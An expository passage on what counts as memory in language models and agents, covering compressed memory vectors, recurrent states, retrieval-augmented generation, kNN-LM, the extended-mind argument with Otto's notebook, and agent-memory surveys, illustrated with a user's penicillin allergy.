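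On Wikipedia text cut into segments of 50 tokens, one memory vector reduced perplexity from 39.05 to 28.71. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among.) Transformer-XL needed 160 stored vectors, ten for each of its 16 layers, to reach 28.98. Much of this gain probably has little to do with long-term memory, because a model that starts afresh every 50 tokens lacks even the previous sentence. Increasing the memory from 5 to 50 vectors added little.

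Later versions read far longer texts. *Transformers with memory* (Burtsev, 2025) reports that the Recurrent Memory Transformer read two million tokens, and that a successor with an added associative memory showed "reasonable question answering performance" on more than 50 million. But the length of a text is weak evidence of how much of it the state retains, since answering a question about one fact in 50 million tokens may require retaining only that fact.

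### Fitting a text into a few vectors

Suppose that the memory consists of ten vectors, each with 4,096 two-byte numbers, as in Llama 3.1 8B. It takes up

10 × 4,096 × 2 = 81,920 bytes

however much the model has read. That is less than the 131,072 bytes that the ordinary cache of Llama 3.1 8B needs for a single token. The cache for Christie's novel, at 12.2 gigabytes, is nearly 150,000 times as large as the ten vectors.

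Gist tokens apply the same idea to prompts. Engineers restrict attention during training so that the text after the prompt can attend only to a few gist tokens and not to the prompt itself. The model then has to encode the prompt's important information in the gist tokens, and the software can store and reuse their vectors. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) reports that this shortens prompts by a factor of up to 26 with only a minor loss in performance.

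Kuratov and colleagues tested the maximum amount of text a single vector could hold. They froze a model's weights, put one vector in front of a text, and adjusted the vector until the model could predict the text from it. They repeated this for every text. With Llama 3.1 8B and a 99% accuracy threshold, one vector could hold up to 1,568 tokens of a book or 792 tokens of random words.

Random words are harder because the model can't predict any of them from the language patterns it has learned. The vector contributed about the same amount of information in both cases, roughly 4,900 bits for the books and 4,500 for the random words. Its 4,096 numbers have room for 65,536 bits, so the model could use only about 7% of that capacity. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that *The Hobbit*, at about 120,000 tokens, would fit into 128 vectors. At that rate, Christie's novel would need about 100 vectors,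 and ten could hold only a tenth of it word for word.

These figures show how much a vector can hold, not how much a model can store in one as it reads. An outside procedure found each vector by repeatedly testing candidates against the complete text. Models that have to compress a text as they read it can rarely shrink it by more than a factor of about ten without losing information.

The 99% standard can also overstate how much text a model can reproduce on its own. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) note in *Progressive Cramming* that the test gives the model the correct preceding tokens at every step. When the model had to continue from its own output, it usually got one of the first two tokens wrong and never recovered. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 0.4%. They then added one token at a time to the text, continuing only when the model could reproduce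 everything so far without error. A vector still held 1,438 tokens on average by this stricter standard.

But the vectors were useful for little except recitation. Putting one in front of a prompt made the model worse at multiple-choice questions, even when the prompt included the original text. When the model had to write out its answers, its performance collapsed almost completely. Tarasov and colleagues traced the damage to the vector's effects in the model's early layers, and concluded that a vector can steer a model into producing a text without encoding its content in a form the model can use flexibly.

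*Cartridges* describes a similar failure and a remedy. It compresses a document into a small key-value cache by training the cache's numbers directly, again with the weights frozen. A cache trained to predict the document's next token reproduced the text perfectly with 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache, but the model did badly on questions that asked for anything other than repetition.

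The remedy, called self-study, has two steps. The model first generates a large set of artificial conversations about parts of the document, writing both the questions and the answers. The researchers then train the cache so that the model's predictions in these conversations match those it makes when the document is in the prompt. The resulting caches did as well as the full documents on average, while using 38.6 times less memory and allowing 26.4 times as many tokens per second. One cache let a Llama model with a 128,000-token window use a 484,000-token textbook of Kalamang, a language with few written sources. The model translated Kalamang better with this cache than with the first 130,000 tokens of the textbook in its prompt.

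A trained cache meets both conditions of the view, since it is limited in size and the text no longer has to be present. With the average reduction in size, a trained cache for Christie's novel would take up about 316 megabytes, thousands of times as much as ten memory vectors. The difference gives some idea of how much space it takes to keep a long text available for many kinds of questions.

### States that the model updates with every token

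A recurrent layer compresses text continuously. Linear attention, one common type, writes each token's key and value into a matrix M by nearly the same rule as Kohonen's memory, then discards both. The stored pairs can interfere with one another, so newer layers can remove old content. A forget gate shrinks the whole matrix a little before each addition, while the delta rule replaces what the matrix holds under one key.

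The penicillin example shows how the delta rule works. Suppose that a layer has stored the allergy as the value v₁ under a key k of length one, and that in July the allergist's finding arrives under the same key with the value v₂. If the layer merely added the new pair, k would retrieve v₁ + v₂, a mixture of the two. The delta rule first subtracts whatever k currently retrieves:

M′ = M − kᵀ(kM) + kᵀv₂

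kM′ = kM − kM + v₂ = v₂

The key now retrieves only the new finding. (Real layers store tokens and not whole facts, and they usually make only part of the correction.)

Titans, a 2025 design, has a memory module with its own weights, which change by gradient descent as the model processes input. The size of the change depends on how surprising the input is. *Cartridges* notes that, as of mid-2025, such designs required training from scratch and did not match ordinary attention on tasks that depend heavily on recall.

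A model with a carried state will not necessarily use it. Cabannes and colleagues built models with 1.4 billion weights that alternated recurrent layers with sliding-window attention, and varied the window length. They hid a piece of information in a long text and asked the models for it. When the text was 131,000 tokens long, models with shorter windows found the information about 30% of the time, while the model with the longest window, 2,048 tokens, almost never did.

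Cabannes and colleagues think the long window gave the recurrent layers little training in carrying information over longer distances, because most of what a model needs to predict the next token lies within the last 2,048 tokens, where attention can look it up precisely. When they switched at random between windows of 128 and 2,048 tokens during training, the model did about as well on long texts as one trained with the short window, and nearly as well on short tasks as one trained with the long window.

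This result gives the view some empirical support. These models learned to carry information forward when they could not look it up, which is roughly what the view means by *having* to compress. But the result supports a claim about training and does not settle what the word "memory" should cover.

### How much a fixed state can recall

A state of B bits has at most 2ᴮ configurations, which limits exact recall. If a text contains a random five-digit code and the state has 10 bits available to store it, those bits have 1,024 configurations, so the system can correctly recall at most 1,024 of the 100,000 possible codes, or roughly 1%.

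Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, derive a general limit of this kind:

error rate ≥ (H − B − 1) / log₂N

Here N is the number of possible answers and H is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits, for someone who knows the question but has not seen the text. For the code, H and log₂N are both 16.6, so by the formula the system must be wrong at least 34% of the time. This bound is much weaker than the 99% that comes from counting, but the formula applies to any compact memory, including a set of notes. *KDA+* (2026) draws the practical consequence that no state of fixed size can reproduce every possible input word for word.

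The limit can still be quite high. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, gave models random pairs of tokens, then showed them the first token of each pair and asked for the second. The number of pairs a layer could recall grew in proportion to the size of its state, at about one pair for every 32 to 36 numbers in the state, depending on vocabulary size. For a layer of the size used in their language models, they predicted about 3,600 pairs. In a text of 16,000 tokens containing 4,096 pairs, a layer with the delta rule recalled 3,442 pairs, and one with plain linear attention recalled 3,018.

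Colaco and Lahjouji predicted a "hard accuracy cliff" once the number of pairs exceeds what the state can hold. Lindqvist and Orvieto confirm that the limit is proportional to the size of the state, but in their experiments accuracy declined smoothly as the number of pairs increased. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) explains that a smooth decline is to be expected because an overloaded matrix blends its contents, whereas a store that evicts whole entries loses some of them outright. Ordinary attention does better than either on such tests, but it needs a growing cache. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), its accuracy was at least 99.9% in every setting, while a recurrent model's accuracy depended on the size of its state.

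Some failures of recall have nothing to do with capacity. In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) trained recurrent networks that could recall 32 pairs, but could not recall 4 when irrelevant tokens came between the pairs and the question. Accuracy was 2.1%, about what guessing would give. When training started with short gaps and gradually lengthened them, the same architecture reached 100% accuracy. This worked in 7 of 10 training runs, compared with 1 of 10 without the gradual lengthening. The tasks were artificial and the networks were tiny.

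Lindqvist and Orvieto found something similar in language models with about 340 million weights. Ordinary training left much of the recurrent layers' capacity unused, perhaps because the training rarely required it. In a sample of web text, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare token pair that had appeared earlier in the same context. When they repeated sentences in the training text and gave more weight to predictions that depend on distant context, the recurrent models caught up with a normally trained attention model on this kind of recall over long distances, but general language modelling got slightly worse.

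Recall also depended heavily on the cue. Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answers to trivia questions in the accompanying documents, so that the models could not rely on their weights. Asked the original question, their best recurrent model gave the replacement answer 14.4% of the time and the attention model 16.4%. When the prompt instead repeated the four words that came before the answer in the document, the figures rose to 60.3% and 73.8%. So in many cases the recurrent state held the answer, but the question did not retrieve it. Gershman and colleagues make a similar claim about human forgetting.

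### What "long-term" means

Calling a recurrent state long-term memory may seem odd when it disappears at the end of a session. Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, a survey from July, use the term in a way that allows this. They classify memory along three axes:

- **Representation.** Implicit memory is a by-product of the model's ordinary computation. Explicit memory is a separate component that the model can address, read and update.
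- **Update.** Offline memory changes only in training, whereas online memory can also change while the model is in use.
- **Persistence.** Short-term and long-term memory differ in how far back information can come from and still affect the computation.

| State | Representation | Update | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary key-value cache | Implicit | Online | Short-term |
| State of a recurrent layer | Implicit | Online | Long-term |
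| Memory module in Titans | Explicit | Online | Long-term |
| Lookup table trained with the model | Explicit | Offline | Long-term |

Persistence in this sense mostly means how far back in the text a state can reach, not how long the state lasts. The cache counts as short-term, although it can hold a whole novel in detail, because its size makes it hard to extend indefinitely. A recurrent state counts as long-term because traces of very old text can remain in it, even if most of the detail is gone. Zhoubian and colleagues acknowledge that systems typically discard both when a session ends. A psychologist would expect a system with long-term memory to remember something the next day, but a recurrent state might not last that long.

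Recurrent memory tokens don't fit easily on the first axis. They have reserved positions, like explicit memory, but the model reads and writes them through ordinary attention. The terms also vary between surveys. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "implicit memory" for the knowledge in a model's weights and "explicit memory" for an external store that the system searches. Zhoubian and colleagues leave out both the weights fixed in pretraining and the usual retrieval systems. Two researchers could therefore agree that a model needs more explicit memory but mean different systems.

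### Lost details and lost states

A compressed state has to leave things out before anyone knows what the questions will be. Suppose a user mentioned her penicillin allergy in passing in March, during a long conversation about a holiday. If the assistant reduced the conversation to ten vectors, it might well have kept the destination and dates but lost the allergy. If her June question about antibiotics had been available in March, the assistant could have kept the allergy and little else. Colaco and Lahjouji conclude that a system's ability to recover what it discarded usually matters more than how cleverly it chose what to keep.

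Gist tokens have the same weakness. Colaco and Lahjouji report that these tokens work almost without loss for answering questions about long documents but fail systematically on artificial tests of exact recall. On long inputs, averaging the vectors of neighbouring tokens often did about as well as using trained gist tokens.

People lose details too, so losing them doesn't disqualify a compressed state as memory, though it does make the state unreliable for details such as allergies. But the comparison with people also raises a problem for the view. If someone who repeats 20 digits after seeing them once has an exceptional memory, even though she has hardly compressed them, then memory doesn't require compression. That leaves only the view's other condition, that the original text is gone.

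An ordinary key-value cache can meet that condition too, because after prefill the software could delete the novel, keep the cache and still get its answers. The distinction between the context window and a carried state then depends on how much the state holds and whether it grows. Those differences matter to anyone who builds such systems, but they are a weak basis for calling only one of them memory.

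Like a cache, carried states are lost unless the software saves them, but they are much easier to save. Saving ten vectors a day for a year would take about 30 megabytes, compared with 1.44 terabytes for a year of Kfir and Kfir's caches.

Saving a state without the text is also risky because nobody can read ten vectors to check whether they still record the allergy, or correct them by hand after the allergist's finding. The vectors are useful only to the model that produced them, or to one trained to use them. If a company replaces its model and has kept no transcript, it can't compute new vectors.

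## The view that a searchable external store is memory

A store of ordinary text avoids both problems, since people can read and correct it and a new model can still use it. Another view is that such a store is the system's memory, and that searching it is a way of remembering.

Two separate arguments support this view. The first is that machine learning researchers have used the technical term "memory-based" since the 1980s for systems that keep their examples and search them when they receive a question. The second comes from philosophy, where Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. The first argument is about how a term is used, so someone can accept it and still doubt that a database remembers anything.

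### Learning by keeping the examples

A memory-based learning system stores all its training examples and, when a new case arrives, extrapolates from the most similar ones, as Daelemans and van den Bosch explain in *Memory-Based Learning* (2009). Most other machine-learning methods use their training examples to adjust a set of numbers or derive a set of rules, and then discard the examples. Memory-based learning is called "lazy" because the system does nearly all its work only when there is a question to answer. It descends from the nearest-neighbour algorithm of the 1950s and 1960s and draws on the memory-based reasoning that Craig Stanfill and David Waltz proposed in 1986.

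Van den Bosch and Daelemans (2013), in *Implicit Schemata and Categories in Memory-based Language Processing*, give the example of a system that has to pronounce "bid", a word it has not stored. For the letter i, its nearest examples are "lid", "kid", "did", "hid", "mid" and "aid", which differ from "bid" only in the first letter. Five of the six have the same short vowel, so they outvote "aid" and the system gets the vowel right. The simplest measure of distance counts the positions at which two examples differ:

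Δ(X, Y) = δ(x₁, y₁) + δ(x₂, y₂) + … + δ(xₙ, yₙ)

where δ is 0 if the letters match and 1 if they don't. By this measure "bed" is as close to "bid" as "lid" is, although it is no help with the letter i. Practical systems therefore give more weight to the more informative positions.

Keeping every example preserves the exceptions, which matter in language because many of them are correct. In van den Bosch and Daelemans's experiments, removing rare or atypical examples hardly ever improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it. But removing examples at random often did little harm. In a task on Dutch diminutives, randomly removing 90% of the examples did not significantly reduce accuracy.

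Whether a system is memory-based in this sense does not depend on how much text it can read at once. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* applies the term to a filter that has no context window and compares each new message with stored ones. Olifant, a recent memory-based language model that van den Bosch (2026) describes in *Towards Green Text Generation*, predicts the next token from only the previous four. Llama 3.1 is not memory-based, even though its context window can hold a novel.

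"Memory-based" can refer to different designs, because not every paper counts a searchable store as memory. *Current Limitations of Language Models* (2020) reserves the term for models such as Transformer-XL, which carry internal states forward, and calls models that search a store "retrieval-based".

### Memory Networks and kNN-LM

In 2014, Jason Weston and co-workers introduced Memory Networks, which gave neural networks searchable stores of this kind. The memory is an indexed array that the network learns to query. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) describes the simplest version, which puts each new sentence in an empty slot and leaves the other slots unchanged. To answer a question, the system scores every slot and takes the best match, then searches again using both the question and the first result.

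The second search handles questions that no single sentence answers. For example, a story might contain the sentences "Ana picked up the key" and "Ana went to the garden". If the question is where the key is, the system has no reason to look for Ana until the first search finds the sentence about the key.

In this example the system stores sentences as it reads them, but the name soon covered stores filled from other sources. *Large-scale Simple Question Answering with Memory Networks* (2015) describes a system whose memory was loaded with Freebase, a large public database of facts, before training. After training, the researchers added facts from a second source to test whether the system could use them without retraining.

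The nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, is closer to the original idea of memory-based learning. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained language model once over a collection of text and stored a pair for every token. The key was the vector that the model computed from the preceding text, and the value was the word that actually came next. To predict a new word, the system finds the 1,024 stored keys nearest to its current vector. Each of these neighbours votes for its own next word, and closer neighbours count for more. The system then mixes the result with the model's ordinary prediction:

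p = λp_kNN + (1 − λ)p_LM

Here p_LM is the probability the model assigns to a word, p_kNN is the probability from the stored neighbours, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the neighbours count.

One test passage was about a New Zealand rugby team that toured in 1888–89 and had "a significant impact on the". The next word was "development", to which the model gave a probability of only 0.124. The nearest stored passage was about the same team's captain and continued with the same word, so the neighbours gave it 0.998. With λ at 0.25, the best setting for this collection, the mixture is

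0.25 × 0.998 + 0.75 × 0.124 = 0.34

On Wikipedia text, the store reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though it contained only text the model had already seen in training. In another experiment, Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens and gave it a store of about 3 billion. Its perplexity was 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion.

The researchers also tested whether memorizing the text in the weights would work as well as the store. They trained a model until it could predict every word of its training data perfectly, then mixed its predictions with those of the original model. Perplexity improved by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the store. So there was a practical difference between having a text in the weights and being able to look it up.

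However, only part of the benefit came from looking things up. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining two of the model's internal representations recovers 55% of the performance without retrieval. The store is also large. Even compressed to 64 bytes each, the keys for 103 million tokens take up about 6.6 gigabytes.

*MLP Memory* (2025) replaces the store with a compact network trained to imitate the retriever's output. The system does not search or consult examples at query time, which makes it an eager method in Daelemans and van den Bosch's terms. The network is still called a "memory", after the store it replaced.

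### How retrieval-augmented generation works

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They called the weights of their generator, a language model with 400 million of them, "parametric memory", and a searchable index of Wikipedia "non-parametric memory". The system worked in four steps:

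1. The researchers cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A network called the document encoder turned each passage z into a vector d(z).
2. When a question x arrives, a query encoder turns it into a vector q(x).
3. A search program finds the k passages whose vectors have the largest inner products with q(x). In training, k was 5 or 10.
4. The generator reads the question together with each of these passages in turn, and the system combines the results.

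The inner products determine how much weight each passage gets:

p(z|x) ∝ exp(d(z)·q(x))

The probability of an answer y is then a weighted average over the k passages:

p(y|x) ≈ Σ p(z|x) p(y|x, z)

Consider the June question about antibiotics, with two passages in the store. One is a leaflet saying that dentists usually prescribe amoxicillin, and the other is the user's remark about her allergy. Because the question mentions dentists and antibiotics, the leaflet is the better match. Let its inner product be 5 and that of the remark 4. Dividing e⁵ and e⁴ by their sum gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the generator would warn her against amoxicillin with probability 0.1 after reading the leaflet and 0.9 after reading the remark, then

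p(warning) = 0.73 × 0.1 + 0.27 × 0.9 = 0.32

With k = 1, the remark would not reach the generator and the probability would be 0.1, even though the allergy was in the store. Systems now commonly put all the retrieved passages into one prompt, so the model can combine the leaflet with the remark if the search finds both.

Lewis and colleagues compared their index to the memory in Memory Networks. They stressed that the index consists of raw text, which people can read and rewrite. To show that rewriting it changes the answers, they built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, then asked the model about 82 political offices that had changed hands in between.

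| Index | Correct about the 2016 leaders | Correct about the 2018 leaders |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The weights were the same in both rows, so the difference must have come from the index. The index therefore passes the kind of test that Zhang and colleagues' definition of memory requires.

The generator's weights still supplied some of the information. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Hemingway, it used one retrieved passage to begin the title *The Sun Also Rises* and another to begin *A Farewell to Arms*, but it depended on neither after the first word or so of each title. Without the index, the generator could also complete the first title from "The Sun". On one set of questions, the full system was right 11.8% of the time when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer.

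Retrieval-augmented generation is therefore only partly memory-based in Daelemans and van den Bosch's strict sense. It keeps its texts and searches them by similarity at query time. But the texts are not solved examples whose answers the system can copy, and the generator is an eager learner that has discarded its training data. kNN-LM fits the definition better because it stores each context with the word that followed it.

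### Otto's notebook

None of this shows that a store is memory in the sense that people have memories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have generally treated memory as a capacity of individuals and have only recently considered external memory. The best-known argument is Clark and Chalmers's thought experiment about two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes useful information in a notebook that he takes everywhere. He looks up the address in it and goes there too.

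Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga. If we say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, we should say the same of Otto before he opened the notebook. Their principle was that a process outside the head should count as part of thinking if it would count inside the head.

They did not mean that everyone remembers whatever is in the nearest library. Otto's case has four features:

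- He consults the notebook whenever it is relevant, and rarely acts without it.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He trusts what he finds without further checking.
- He consciously accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers regarded the first three as crucial. They were less sure about the fourth, because a person might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

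### Digital Andy

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) asked whether a language model with a searchable store could be in Otto's position. They built Digital Andy, a system that answers questions as Clark, the philosopher of the notebook example, might. Its store contains 58 of his publications, about 980,000 words. The researchers divided the publications into both 7,931 paragraphs and 1,086 longer sections, and computed a vector for each piece. When someone asks a question, an app finds the 20 nearest paragraphs or the 5 nearest sections, puts them in a prompt and sends it to GPT-3.5.

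They put 20 questions about Clark's work to the model under four conditions. They also asked some others, including one about Clark's cat, Lolo.

| Condition | Text from the store | Instruction to the model | "Who is Otto?" | The cat Lolo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 20 paragraphs | Answer as Andy Clark | Correct | Correct |
| Sections | 5 sections | Answer as Andy Clark | Correct | Did not know of the cat |
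| Modified GPT | None | Answer as Andy Clark | Correct | Did not know of the cat |
| Default GPT | None | Be a helpful assistant | Explained the name's Germanic origins | Did not know of the cat |

The modified GPT had no retrieval and was only told to answer as Clark, yet it identified Otto and explained "wideware", a term of Clark's that the default model had not recognized. This surprised the researchers. GPT-3.5's training data probably included some of Clark's writings, or discussions of them, which raised a doubt that Smart and colleagues call the redundancy problem. If the model's weights already hold Clark's ideas, the store may be contributing nothing, whereas Otto needs his notebook because the address is not in his head.

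They largely answer this doubt themselves. Suppose Inga also keeps a notebook and one day looks up the museum's address there, although she could have recalled it. If the notebook guides her on that occasion, it plays the same part for her as it does for Otto. For a language model, the test is likewise whether it used the retrieved text.

The evidence that the model's answers depended on the retrieved passages is fairly good but informal. When asked about the "Dark Room Problem", a puzzle for one theory of how the brain works, the model mentioned the theory only when it had retrieved passages. The question about Lolo the cat is a clearer case, because the model mentioned Lolo only when the search returned a paragraph that named the cat. But the researchers used one answer per question and judged the answers themselves. Lewis and colleagues ran a stronger test by swapping one index for another,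 which showed that the answers changed with the store.

Smart and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Digital Andy does not have an extended memory, for a different reason. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas GPT-3.5 does not initiate the search. The app receives the question, searches the store, writes the prompt and calls the model. One could just as well describe the model as an extension of the app. According to a note in the paper, the authors do not all agree on how much this matters, and the conclusion is the lead author's.

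This objection applies only if the model alone is what remembers, because the assistant as a whole does search the store. The objection is also much weaker in practice now, as Smart and colleagues expected. In what they call active retrieval, the model itself triggers a search when it has little confidence in its first attempt, and many assistants now issue their own searches.

### How human memory differs from a notebook

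Other philosophers object to counting the notebook itself as memory. In 2004 Robert Rupert argued that human memory has features that notebooks lack. People who have learned to associate one word with another find it harder to learn a new partner for the first word, because the old association interferes. They also remember material better if they produced part of it themselves. A notebook entry is equally legible whatever the neighbouring entries say and whoever composed it. Rupert concluded that a science of memory would gain little by treating human memory and notebooks as the same kind of thing.

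Clark replied that the argument never required such a close match. If we met aliens whose memories showed no interference, we would not conclude that they remembered nothing. The general role of the information in guiding action is what counts. Defenders of the context window can make much the same reply about human limits. The drawback is that the more loosely we describe the role of memory, the more things can fill it.

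A vector database also has a form of interference. Digital Andy receives only the 20 paragraphs nearest to the question, so adding many similar paragraphs could push the right one out of reach. The paragraph would be unchanged, and a more specific question might still find it. This resembles the retrieval failures that Gershman and colleagues consider the main cause of human forgetting. The resemblance doesn't show that the two systems work alike, but it makes the contrast with a notebook less sharp.

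Kourken Michaelian, who also defends the simulation theory of remembering, raised a different objection in "Is External Memory Memory?" (2012). He pointed out that human memory fails most of Otto's conditions. People forget, so information is not always available when they need it. They also monitor their own recall and may reject an apparent memory that seems doubtful, rather than trusting it automatically. Meeting the conditions perfectly can therefore make a store *less* like human memory. He also argued that biological memory serves imagination and planning and constructs its contents accordingly, whereas the function of external records is to preserve what someone put in them.

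A defender of the extended mind can answer that Otto and his notebook remember together, not the notebook alone, and that his brain can do the constructing and monitoring. A retrieval system divides the work in a similar way. The store preserves passages, and the model composes a new answer from them.

The monitoring is the weaker part of this reply. In active retrieval, the model estimates whether its own answer is likely to be good enough without a search, but it doesn't check whether the record is correct. If the store still lists an allergy that the allergist has ruled out, a search will return the old entry, and Digital Andy's prompt would instruct the model to use it. A model may question a retrieved passage, but basic retrieval doesn't require it to.

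### A library that the system never wrote

Digital Andy's library meets the first three conditions for Otto's notebook reasonably well. The app consults the library before every answer, which is more consistent than Otto's use of his notebook. Access is easy, although the section search missed the cat. The evidence on trust comes from Lewis and colleagues' system, which usually named whichever leader was in its current index.

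The library fails the fourth condition. Clark's paragraphs are in the database because three researchers put them there, not because Digital Andy once accepted them. Freebase in the Memory Network and Wikipedia in Lewis and colleagues' index fail it for the same reason. So whether these stores count as memory in the philosophical sense depends on the condition Clark and Chalmers were unsure about.

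There is good reason to keep the fourth condition. If a friend slipped the pages of a New York guidebook into Otto's notebook without telling him, he would carry them everywhere, could search them quickly and would trust whatever he found there. By the first three conditions, he would then remember the address of every restaurant in the guidebook, although he had not read a page of it. It is far more natural to say that he could look the addresses up. The causal theory also implies that he doesn't remember them, because no experience of his put them in the notebook.

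Semantic memory also meets this requirement, because people have to learn the facts in it, even those that have nothing to do with their own past. An engineer, by contrast, can load 21 million passages into an index overnight, and the generator does not process any of them until a search returns one.

kNN-LM is a little closer to having learned what it stores, because the model itself processed every stored passage and computed the keys. The user's remark about penicillin is closer still. It is in the store because she said it to the assistant in March, and for some researchers that kind of origin is what separates a memory from a reference book.

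## The view that memory must be written and revised from experience

Some people who build agents (systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps) see memory as a cycle in which a system writes down something from its own experience, revises it when the facts change, retrieves it when it is relevant and eventually discards it. On this view, a record doesn't count as memory just because it came from the system's own interactions.

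A large context window and a fixed document index each provide part of this kind of memory. The window can hold months of conversations, but it doesn't separate what is worth keeping from what is out of date. The index lasts, but the conversations that draw on it don't change its contents.

### One changing fact

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey, divide the cycle into three operations: formation (F), evolution (E) and retrieval (R). In slightly simplified notation,

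M′ = F(Mₜ, φₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = E(M′)

mₜ = R(Mₜ, oₜ, Q)

Here Mₜ is the content of the memory at step t, and φₜ is whatever the latest step produced, such as a tool's output or feedback on an answer. Formation selects what may be useful later and adds it to the memory. Evolution then merges duplicates, resolves conflicts and drops entries of little use. Retrieval takes the current observation oₜ and the task Q, and returns mₜ, the part of the memory that the model receives before it acts. The memory can be a text file, a vector database, a graph or a mix of these.

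Suppose the user with the allergy told her assistant in April that she lived in Leeds. In August, while asking about curtains, she mentions that she has just moved to Bristol. In October she wants a dentist nearby.

In August, the formation step extracts "lives in Bristol", adds the date and leaves out the curtains. The evolution step detects that the memory now contains two conflicting addresses, and either deletes Leeds or marks it as her address until August. In October, the retrieval step turns the request for a dentist into a query about where she lives and adds Bristol to the prompt.

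If the assistant still recommends a dentist in Leeds, any of the three operations could have failed. Formation may have missed a remark she made in passing, evolution may have kept both addresses, or retrieval may have fetched the wrong one. The recommendation looks the same in each case, so an engineer has to inspect the store and the prompt to find the cause.

The operations don't have to run at every step, and some systems retrieve only once, at the start of a task. If the October conversation began with a recipe and later turned to dentists, such a system might never look up her address. Hu and colleagues argue that short-term and long-term memory differ only in these patterns of use, and that neither needs its own component.

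### How the surveys separate memory from its neighbours

Hu and colleagues complain that researchers often conflate agent memory with three related things: memory inside the model, retrieval-augmented generation and context engineering.

Memory inside the model includes recurrent designs that retain more of a long text and methods of managing the key-value cache. The survey leaves most of this out of agent memory because it enlarges what a model can process and typically doesn't carry anything from one task to the next. MemGPT and MemoryBank, two early systems, were presented as memory for language models, but Hu and colleagues reclassify them as agent memory because they kept track of users' preferences over many conversations. Compressing the cache counts as short-term agent memory if its purpose is to preserve important information during a task, and otherwise as memory inside the model.

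Context engineering is the practice of choosing and arranging what goes into a limited context window to use the space well on each call, while agent memory concerns what the agent knows and how that changes over months. Within a single long task, the same mechanism can serve both purposes. For example, an agent that keeps replacing its older messages with a running summary saves space and maintains a short-term memory. So this view excludes a context window from memory only if nobody maintains it.

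Agent memory is hardest to distinguish from RAG. Hu and colleagues say that classical RAG searches a static source for a single task, while agent memory keeps incorporating the results of the agent's own actions. But they admit that this distinction has blurred as retrieval systems have become more dynamic. Their example is HippoRAG, which extracts entities and relations from text and links them in a graph. Both retrieval and memory researchers regard it as a contribution to long-term memory for language models.

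The survey suggests a more practical criterion, the kind of task used for testing. Researchers mostly test RAG on questions that require combining several documents, as in the benchmark HotpotQA, and test agent memory on long dialogues, as in LoCoMo and LongMemEval. The survey concedes that this criterion fails too, because some systems presented as agent memory have reported results on HotpotQA. It is a poor criterion in any case, because it classifies a system by the tests its makers chose, so the same program could change category without any change to its code.

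According to *Learning to Remember*, a later survey by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), RAG centres on retrieval, long-context modelling on capacity and memory on the life cycle of stored information. A system with memory needs ways to choose what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts and what to delete, and to check whether any of this improves later behaviour. A model can therefore have an enormous context window, or an excellent search program, and still lack reliable long-term memory. The survey excludes methods that only retrieve once or only process long prompts, unless they also address how information persists, changes or guides future action.

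Both surveys describe a cycle, but they would classify some systems differently. Han and colleagues include key-value caches under "parametric memory", a term that most researchers reserve for the weights, while Hu and colleagues exclude much of the work on caches. Han and colleagues also allow a system to construct memories from documents as well as conversations. A company handbook that a system had broken into notes and kept up to date could therefore meet their criteria, even if the system's only experience was reading the handbook.

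Vendors have also taken up the distinction. *RAG Is Not Agent Memory* (2025), a blog post from Letta, which sells software for building agents, argues that ordinary RAG makes only one attempt to find the right passages and reacts only to the words of the latest message. If a user says that today is her birthday, the program looks for passages about birthdays. It won't find her favourite colour, which a friend might have thought of when choosing a cake.

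Letta nevertheless grants in the post that searching old messages gives an agent a "rudimentary form of memory". Its remedy, which it calls "agentic RAG", is to let the model search repeatedly and keep a summary that it updates as it reads. Letta's objection is therefore to a single search by similarity, which is narrower than the post's title suggests.

### A manual and a diary in the same database

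Two vector databases can use the same search program and encoder but hold different text. An engineer might load one with a company's staff manual, while the other stores every conversation employees have with the company's assistant. When an employee asks whether she can carry unused leave into next year, the first database returns the general rule, and the second returns a conversation from March in which she said that her manager had approved five extra days.

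The search program treats both databases alike, so if only the diary is memory, the difference must come from something other than retrieval. The surveys offer three candidates: where the contents came from, who can write them, and whether the system revises them. A useful test case for each is an append-only log, a diary in which the software records every conversation word for word and never changes or deletes an entry.

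**Origin** gives the result that most people would expect, because the log, unlike the manual, came from the assistant's own conversations. Origin concerns how information arrived rather than what it is about. If the assistant consults the manual during a task and saves a note about the rule on leave, the note is a product of the assistant's own activity, even though the manual contains the same rule.

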